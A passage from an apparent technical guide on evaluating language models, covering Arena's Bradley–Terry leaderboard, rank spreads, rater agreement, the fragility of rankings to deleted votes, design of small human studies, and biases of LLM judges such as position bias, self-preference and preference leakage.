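A lead of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. A 200-point lead gives 76%, a 20-point lead 53%, and a 5-point lead 50.7%, which is too small a difference for users to notice. The reward gap of 0.8 in the earlier example, which predicted a 69–31 split among raters, would be 139 points on this scale.

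The fit looks for the scores at which each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts, with a tie counting as half a win. Say a new model fights 100 battles against each of three rivals, whose scores are 1,500, 1,400 and 1,300. If its own score were 1,500, it should win 50, 64 and 76 of them, or 190 in all. Voters actually give it 205 wins, so its score must be higher, and at about 1,540 the prediction comes to 205. (In a real fit, the rivals' scores move too.)

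With 300 votes, the 95% confidence interval around a rating of 1,540 is about ±43 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes, so narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 22,000 votes.

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, as with a reward model's outputs. Arena has fixed the scale by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. The scores also cannot show that both answers were bad, so two models that are equally poor at a task look the same as two that are equally good at it.

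Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, mainly those of similar strength, because their order is the least certain. New models also have fewer votes than old ones. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears, so that the most frequent pairings don't dominate the fit. This makes the confidence intervals somewhat wider. Arena also now calculates the intervals with a formula instead of refitting the scores on many random resamples of the votes.

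In December 2025, LMArena released the code for all this as Arena-Rank, a free Python package. With a few lines of code, users can turn a public set of 140,000 votes into a leaderboard with intervals. The package also works on votes from someone's own study, or on basketball results. Outsiders can't use it to reproduce the official leaderboard exactly, because Arena promises to release only a fraction of the data in its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Some recent scores also don't come from votes, because in July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which rates new models automatically until enough people have voted.

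### Ranks and ties

Arena changed the way it ranks models in November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is simply its place when the scores are put in order, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. An invented leaderboard shows how this works:

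| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 1,492 | 1,487 to 1,497 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 1,485 | 1,481 to 1,489 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| S | 1,470 | 1,465 to 1,475 | 4 | 4 |

No interval lies entirely above Q's, so Q could be first. The intervals of P and R both reach above 1,487, so Q could also be third.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, a rule that produces ties easily. P and R count as tied because both could be second, even though their intervals don't overlap. P and Q are also tied, but if their errors are independent, the 8-point difference between them has a margin of about ±7.8, so a direct test would barely separate them. A tie on the leaderboard therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good. An interval for the difference between their scores is a better basis for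 choosing between them.

### What visitors ask

In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers spring and summer 2025, 37% of prompts are labelled hard, 21% as tests of following instructions, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics. A language model assigns these labels, and the instruction-following share had dropped sharply only because LMArena switched to a stricter labelling model. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, down from 77% in early 2024.

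Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Another 2.1% were greetings such as "hi". Many repeats were trick questions that people like to try on new models, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks. Developers therefore can't raise a model's score much by training it on known questions, though they can still train it on the kind of answer that voters like.

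The mix of prompts affects how far apart two models seem. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare an early GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Chiang and colleagues also expected most of the site's users to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of a company's customers.

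Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, shows the same effect among stronger models. It keeps only the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity, so "expert" refers to the prompts, not the voters. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on these prompts with general scores as of December 1, 2025. In the general scores, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly even, at 1,465 and 1,460 points. On expert prompts, Opus led by 1,545 to 1,440, which implies that it would win about 65% of their battles. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. Opus 4.5 was among the exceptions, gaining 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it.

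Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the gap between the two leaderboards is still a good reason to look at the one closer to the intended use. The expert leaderboard is less precise because it has fewer votes: if a model gets 5.5% of its votes from expert prompts, its confidence interval there will be about four times as wide as on the overall leaderboard.

### How far raters agree

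InstructGPT's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without the test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Other studies report similar figures. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, labellers agreed about 73% of the time, from 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% on the easiest. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, crowdworkers with university degrees agreed 67% of the time. In *RMB* (2024), which tests reward models, students agreed on 70% of judgements about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness.

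Agreement rates can be used to estimate how often a rater picks the generally preferred answer. If each rater does so independently with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 72% implies that p is about 0.83. A majority of three such raters would pick the preferred answer 92% of the time, but would agree with a single researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher also departs from the general preference 17% of the time. This is close to the result in the summarisation study, where taking a majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

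The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, which they aren't. On the colleague question, raters may split because they would handle a colleague differently from one another, and ten more votes would only measure the split more precisely.

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, serving as experts, to re-rate 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with Arena's voters 73% to 83% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

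That conclusion needs some care because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings, and raters who usually vote for it will often agree even if they look at different details. The table compares each agreement rate with the rate expected if the two sets of votes were unrelated, given how often each rater chose GPT-4 Turbo. These expected rates are rough because they ignore ties.

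| GPT-4 Turbo against | Raters compared | Actual agreement | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | voters, expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | voters, expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | expert 1, expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | voters, expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | voters, expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | expert 1, expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

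With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by several points. Still, an individual vote seems to carry much less information than one might expect from "73% to 83%". The evidence for the overall result is better, since the voters and the experts all clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo. But the voters preferred it 6 to 13 percentage points less often than the experts did. Chiang and colleagues think this gap is mostly due to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, which would make a strong model's lead look smaller than it is.

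### Confident errors and rising standards

Averaging more votes reduces random mistakes but not mistakes that most raters share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for shared mistakes by giving five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

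The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and to claim less.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. In a regression on a separate set of answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered this rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation could arise because confidence makes an answer seem good or because good answers sound confident, so the experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence.

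The weakness is in the raters, who can't easily spot an error they would have to look up. It can therefore persist even though the models in the study are long obsolete and today's make different mistakes. More fluent models could make it worse. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account alongside votes.

Raters also become stricter over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Individual voters, as far as network addresses can identify them, grew stricter, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their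 first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

However, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had come to expect more of an acceptable answer, but they still agreed with their earlier judgments about which answer was better. This supports Arena's decision to ask for comparisons, and it means a fall in a product's satisfaction ratings doesn't prove that the product got worse.

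### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and refitted the scores. Refitting confirms any change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

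In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, deleting two votes changed which model ranked first. Both were losses by one version of GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook another version of GPT-4 Turbo to take first place. Such upsets have a large effect because the less expected a result is, the more it moves a Bradley–Terry score. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

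Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top-ranked team. The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench's questions was much more robust, and changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully written questions. Another likely reason is that the data covered only six models, some far apart in strength, whereas Arena's leaders were nearly equal.

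Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News in February 2026 that many of the influential votes may have been user errors, such as a wrong click. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who wasn't involved, called the usual methods of aggregating preferences "very fragile".

The finding is a serious problem for anyone who picks a model because it is first. It matters less for the broad order, since the deletions only swapped models ranked close together. In the top-five test, for example, three deletions swapped the fifth and sixth models. Two votes lost at random would also be unlikely to be the two that mattered. Arena's rank spread, introduced three months after the study appeared, addresses part of the criticism by showing when first place is uncertain. However, Huang and colleagues found that a few deletions could also make a model lose sole first place in rankings built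 from confidence intervals.

### Running a smaller study

A team comparing two versions of its own model will rarely get tens of thousands of votes. Suppose its basic plan is to collect one crowdworker's vote for each of 300 prompts, at one minute per vote. The table shows what it would gain by spending more time. The intervals assume that the two versions are about equally good and that raters agree 73% of the time.

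| Design | Rating time | Interval for the win rate | Main error reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one rater each | 5 hours | ±5.7 points | none (basic plan) |
| 300 prompts, three raters each | 15 hours | ±4.5 points | one rater's slip on a prompt |
| 900 prompts, one rater each | 15 hours | ±3.3 points | luck in the choice of prompts, and slips |
| 300 prompts, one rater each, four minutes with a search engine | 20 hours | ±5.7 points | missed factual errors |

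A vote on a new prompt improves a win-rate estimate more than another vote on the same prompt, because votes on the same prompt provide some of the same information. Three raters per prompt make sense when the team needs a reliable verdict on each prompt, for instance to check a judge model's individual decisions.

Fact-checking is the most expensive option and doesn't narrow the confidence interval, but it may change the result the most. In Chiang and colleagues' study, the experts' win rates differed from the voters' by 6 to 13 points, more than the basic plan's margin of error. A team can save money by using the search engine only for answers that make factual claims, and not for poems, for example.

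Specialists cost more per hour and are harder to recruit. They are worth the expense when an ordinary reader couldn't recognise a bad answer even with a search engine, as with drug doses or contract law. For fiction or everyday advice, the intended readers are probably better judges, because specialists may have different tastes. A few trick items will show whether raters of either kind are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time.

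Without a tie button, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and may do so based on something irrelevant, such as which answer is on the left. Showing each model's answer on the left half the time takes no extra work and keeps a bias toward one side from favouring either model. A tie button removes many of the guesses but leaves fewer decisive votes. Adding "slightly better" and "much better" options recovers some information, and Huang and colleagues similarly suggest asking raters how confident they are.

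The team should decide in advance how to count ties, because the choice affects the reported agreement. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-trained models, gives half a point when only one of two raters calls a tie, and reports agreement of 72%. The summarisation study left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement with and without ties. Because of these differences, the studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

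It also helps to ask about more than overall preference. The raters in *How Far Can Camels Go?* agreed 84% of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable, but 72% of the time on which of two was better. Questions about errors should go to different people from those who give the overall verdict, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, because a general impression can easily affect how raters judge details. Raters in that study marked answers as less factual when they were paired with the wrong prompt, although the mismatch doesn't make a statement false.

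If the team repeats the study every few months, it should include answers from two old models that never change. When raters start rejecting those answers more often, their standards have risen, and the team can subtract the change from its other results. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on Arena's data, adjusting each model's votes using votes on other models. The correction cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

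## Using a language model as the judge

A judge model can give a thousand verdicts for a few dollars, while the smallest human study described earlier takes five hours of rating time. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* puts the price at about $0.001 per evaluation for a mid-priced model and $0.015 for a stronger one. An evaluator who uses such a judge needs to know how often it disagrees with human raters and whether its mistakes favour one of the models being tested.

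### Setting up the judge

The judging prompt should define "better" for the task. For the question about a colleague who takes credit, it might read: "Here are a question and two answers. Decide which would help this person more. Check any factual claims first. Give your reasons, then end with 1, 2 or tie." The prompt should leave out the models' names. People who rate a sample for comparison should get the same instructions. Otherwise their verdicts may differ from the judge's only because they were answering a different question.

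When a judge compares two multi-turn conversations, the judge's prompt should include both in full. Zheng and colleagues first split MT-Bench's two turns into separate prompts, and the judge had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to.

The evaluator must also choose a format. The table shows how many judge calls it takes to test ten models on 500 prompts, with every comparison run in both orders.

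| Format | What the judge returns | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, every model against every other | the better answer, or a tie | 45,000 |
| Pairwise, every model against one baseline | the better answer, or a tie | 10,000 |
| Single score | a grade for each answer | 5,000 |
| Rubric, ten criteria marked one at a time | met or failed, for each criterion | 50,000 |

Pairwise judging works well for comparing two versions of the same model, while single scores require fewer judgments when there are many models. A rubric works best when someone can say in advance what a good answer must contain, as physicians did for HealthBench.

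In pairwise judging, the safest rule is to count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and to count a reversal as a tie. Suppose a model wins in both orders on 40% of prompts, loses in both on 30%, and the judge reverses its choice on the remaining 30%. With each tie counted as half a win, the model's win rate is 40 + 15 = 55%. Dropping the reversals would give 57%. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a looser rule in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, where a win in one order also counts if the other order gives a tie. Because rules differ, a report should state its own, along with the judge's exact version and prompt.

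The last step is to have people vote on a random sample of perhaps 200 of the same pairs before they see the judge's decisions. When MT-Bench's raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have pointed out things the raters had missed, or may just have been persuasive.

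### Agreement with people

Suppose the judge and a person agree on 80% of prompts. That sounds good, but some of the agreement would happen by chance. If each of them picks model A's answer 70% of the time, two unrelated sets of verdicts would both land on A for 49% of prompts and both on B for 9%, which makes 58%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

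A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If a person chose A 70% of the time, a judge that always answered A without reading anything would agree with them 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The best-known agreement figures come from MT-Bench. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers from six models. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The table gives the first-turn results. The kappas are approximate because their calculation treats every verdict as equally likely.

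| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two people | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |

The often-quoted 85% agreement excludes every comparison in which either rater called a tie or GPT-4 reversed itself. Those make up 484 of the 1,343 comparisons, and are presumably the harder ones. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly always on the most unequal pairs. For an evaluator comparing two versions of one model, agreement will probably be closer to 70%.

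GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but this is also a low bar, because individual people's choices are noisy. By the calculation in the previous section, 81% agreement between two people implies that each picks the generally preferred answer about 89% of the time. A judge that always picked that answer would therefore agree with one person 89% of the time, and one that picked it somewhat less often would still beat 81%.

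Newer judges have improved on these figures only a little. Soumik compared five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, each with nine ways of reducing bias. The best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached 71.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.549. Those two numbers imply chance agreement of about 36%, which is plausible only if the verdicts include ties, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's 66% in 2023, not its 85%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, reached 69.5% with the same corrections at about 15 times the cost. The corrections made more difference than the choice between these two models, raising Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 7.5.

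### Correcting the win rate

A judge can agree with people fairly often and still report the wrong win rate. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on exactly half of 1,000 prompts. The judge picks A on 80% of the prompts where people prefer A, and also on 30% of those where people prefer B. It reports a win rate of

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

More judging wouldn't fix this. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure is 55% ± 3.1 points, which confidently excludes the true value.

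The same errors also make real improvements look smaller. If a new version of A truly wins on 60% of prompts, the judge's figure is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which is correct only because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel at this point. The true win rate has risen ten points, from 50%, but the judge's figure has risen only five, from 55%.

If the two error rates are known, the evaluator can work backwards:

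true win rate = (reported rate − 30%) / (80% − 30%) = 25 / 50 = 50%

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a sample. Say one person votes on each of 200 prompts picked at random from the 1,000, with these results:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 80 | 20 |
| Person prefers B | 30 | 70 |

This table is best read by column. When the judge picked A, people agreed in 80 of 110 cases, or 73%. When it picked B, people preferred A in 20 of 90 cases, or 22%. Across all 1,000 prompts, the judge picked A 550 times and B 450 times, so people would probably prefer A on 550 × 0.727 + 450 × 0.222 = 500 prompts, which gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

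The correction removes the bias but widens the interval to about ±6.2 points. The 200 human votes alone would have given ±6.9 points, so the thousand judge verdicts added about as much information as 50 more human votes. A better judge that picked the answer people prefer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is, would narrow the interval to ±4.8 points, making the result as precise as about 410 human votes alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace people entirely, but collecting human votes is a small burden compared with publishing a wrong result.

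The error rates are specific to this judge, these prompts and these two models. Suppose the evaluator reuses the formula for a third model, whose answers the judge wrongly picks on 40% of prompts instead of 30%. A true win rate of 50% is then measured as 60%, and the old correction leaves it at 60%. The evaluator needs at least a small sample of human judgments for each new model, particularly if the model is related to the judge.

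### Answer order

The order of the answers strongly affected early judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so that neither answer should win overall, and asked three judges to compare the pairs in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, picked whichever answer came first on 30%, and picked whichever came second on 5%. If one model's answers had always come first, this bias alone would have given that model a win rate of about 62.5% against an equal opponent. Claude v1 was consistent on only 24% of the pairs, partly because of the label "Assistant A", since swapping the labels raised its consistency to 56%.

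The test was designed to be hard, with many nearly identical pairs. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues decided against using them because the longer prompts cost four times as much and a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

The order of the two answers now seems to have little effect on good judges. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five models, far smaller than their bias towards certain styles of formatting. Judging each pair in both orders is still worthwhile, because it also shows which pairs the judge can't tell apart. An evaluator with thousands of prompts and a tight budget can instead show each model's answer first on half the prompts, as in a human study.

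### Inconsistent scores and cycles

A judge's scores can also conflict with its direct comparisons. For example, it might give two answers 4 out of 5 each, then pick one as clearly better when comparing them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted how often such conflicts occurred, including cases where the lower-scored answer won. The rate was 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

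TrustJudge attributes most of the conflict to coarse scales. A judge might give one answer a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and another answer 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3. Both answers get a 4, although the probabilities favour the first. TrustJudge keeps this difference by averaging over the probabilities, which gives 4.4 and 3.6. It also has the judge score answers out of 100, then converts the scores back to the original scale. Together, these changes cut the conflicts to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

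Comparisons can also conflict with one another. The clearest case is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking can represent a cycle, and a Bradley–Terry model averages it away without warning. Wang and colleagues found at least one conflict in 15.2% of sets of five answers when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and in 24.3% when GPT-4o was.

Most of these violations involved ties. For example, the judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This can be reasonable, because A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with only the difference between A and C large enough to notice. A person tasting three cups of tea with slightly different amounts of sugar could give the same verdicts.

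TrustJudge's main fix is to add the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of comparing its two final verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better and B 20% in one order, then gives A 40% and B 50% in the other. The final verdicts conflict, so the result under the usual rule is a tie. The sums are 110 for A and 70 for B, so TrustJudge picks A. With this method, violations fell to 4.4% for Llama and 6.0% for GPT-4o.

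Some of that fall is automatic, because a method that rarely declares ties will rarely be inconsistent about them. Agreement with human-reviewed labels is a more useful check, since it measures whether the new verdicts are right. It rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for a much smaller Llama. So the method makes a weak judge considerably more accurate, but mostly just makes a strong one more consistent. It also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

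Training a model for reasoning doesn't always make it a more consistent judge. In the same study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had score conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

### Wrong answers that look right

A language model judging without a reference answer tends to accept wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weak models, in both orders, for 20 tests. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to six, but it still often repeated a mistake from one of the answers. The most effective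 fix was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing either answer, and include that solution in the judging prompt, which reduced the failures to three.

Today's judges wouldn't struggle with those questions, but Chen and colleagues found that judges remain unreliable on questions they can't answer themselves. Across 11 judges, the correlation between how well a model solved a set of tasks and how well it judged other models' solutions was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. Judges are therefore probably now lenient on harder questions instead. In October 2026, Google was still warning that judges can miss incorrect or unsafe answers, according to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026).

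Open-ended prompts have no single correct answer to show the judge, but many involve facts that a reference can help it check. For the swollen ankle in the earlier example, the reference could be a short note on when an ankle needs an X-ray. The prompt should tell the judge to use the note only for checking facts. Otherwise, the judge may mark down a good answer for taking a different approach. If the answer is a working program, the judge can try it out. Arena (2026) reported in November that evaluation improved when the judge was an agent that operated the finished application.

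### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference means a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. In MT-Bench's data from 2023, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought the data were too limited to settle whether the bias was real.

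In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggested that models prefer their own text partly because they recognize it. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other writers' text better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference rose in proportion to it. They also ran controlled experiments to rule out simple alternative explanations.

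Recognition can't be the only reason a judge favors its own answers, though. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an Effective Altruism Forum page about the study, describes a thought experiment in which one copy of a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and a second copy checks the answer. The second copy will tend to choose the same option and so mark the answer correct, without recognising it as its own. The same would happen if a person answered the question one day and checked the answer on another. A judge that would have advised a private talk with the colleague may prefer an answer that suggests one, whoever wrote it.

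Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the judge's own answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but self-preference returned when they removed the differences in style more completely. This fits the idea that judges respond to the content they would have written as well as to familiar wording.

Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to find out how much self-preference is justified. Each of their 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model (72 billion parameters) picked its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. On factual questions and code, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right between 81% and 89% of the time when they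 picked their own answers.

Judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. The same Qwen model still picked its own answer in 86% of these cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models generally made this mistake more often than weaker ones. A strong model can still be right most of the times it favours itself, because its own answer is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is correct in 90 cases out of 100, and it picks its own answer in 88 of those and in nine of the other ten. It has then favoured itself 97 times and been right in 88 of them, or 91%. Judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict.

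However, a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it mistakes it for a correct one, in which case it would accept the same answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this by comparing how often a judge wrongly votes for itself with how often it wrongly votes for another model's incorrect answer. Over 37,448 queries, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Self-preference was also concentrated on tasks the judge can't do. Much of the apparent favouritism was probably a failure to recognise wrong answers.

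Another mistake is to treat a judge's generosity towards all models as self-preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work often assumed that models and people use a rating scale in the same way. A judge that gives every model an 8 where people give a 6 isn't favouring itself, even though it scores its own answers higher than people do.

None of the checkable tasks resemble advice or fiction. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from AlpacaEval, which are more open-ended. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, seeing each pair in both orders. A judge's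 bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Subtracting a fixed amount from every judge to correct for self-preference would have made Claude's results worse.

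A score near zero doesn't guarantee a fair judge. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no bias by this measure because it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders, whether or not one of them was its own. The baseline averages over both answers in every pair, so it mostly reflects how decisive the judge is. If a judge favors bulleted lists and also writes them, the baseline doesn't remove that preference, and it still counts as self-preference. The scores of two other models determine which answers count as equally good, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on about 80% of a deliberately difficult sample, but some of the measured bias may still be a difference in preferences between the 20 judges and the two models that set the standard.

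Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) compared judge models with human voters and reported that the models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This is a relative figure, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model would choose them in 68%. Part of the gap could come from ties, because a judge that rarely declares a tie will pick every model's answers more often than people do. Some could come from voters' mistakes. The gap is still large, and it matters to anyone using a judge to predict human votes.

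In a smaller experiment from November 2026, models with different trained characters scored the same stories (Garg, 2026, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*). The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly, much less than in the larger experiment.

Self-preference varies too much between judges and tasks for a single correction to work in every case. The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to any model in the comparison. When that's impossible, the sample rated by humans should include enough of the judge's own answers to measure the bias. The problem is smaller when both answers come from versions of the same model, because a bias toward their shared style should help both about equally.

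### Judges related to the model by training

That protection fails if the judge wrote training data for one of the versions. Suppose a team has GPT-4o write thousands of example answers, trains a small model on them, and then uses GPT-4o to judge whether the model has improved. The small model's answers will resemble GPT-4o's in content and style, and GPT-4o may score them higher for that reason. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) confirmed this bias with several judges and benchmarks. The bias also arises when the judge is a different model from the same family as the one that wrote the training data.

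Li et al. found leakage harder to detect than previously identified biases. A model's name doesn't show which model produced its training data, since a Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers is still called Llama. Evaluators need this information, but published descriptions don't always include it. The risk is greatest in preference training, where the same model often labels the training pairs or supplies the rewards and then grades the result, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work on rubric rewards.

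Running a second judge from an unrelated model family is an easy way to check the first. If the newly trained model's win rate is 60% with the first judge and 53% with the second, the seven-point difference is a reason to get human votes before announcing a gain. Agreement between the judges would be encouraging, but both could share a bias toward longer answers, for example.

### Panels, separate criteria and AutoEval

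In a judge panel, several models vote. If three judges each pick the answer people prefer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of the three will pick it 84% of the time. At Soumik's prices, three inexpensive judges would cost a fifth as much as one strong judge.

Real judge models don't make independent mistakes, because they are trained on similar text and often on one another's output. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 75% of the time. A panel is therefore better at diluting one judge's self-preference than at removing a bias they all share. The panel should also be the same for every model in a comparison. Dropping a judge only when its own model is being tested would give different models different panels, which could easily introduce a new bias.

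Another remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions. Yang and colleagues had the biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on at least three. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat's bias from 0.31 to about 0.21, which is still substantial. According to the study, the baseline judges scored each answer on its own for the same five qualities, so some of the improvement may come from comparing the answers side by side. The method also weights depth and accuracy equally, even for a medical question where accuracy matters far more.

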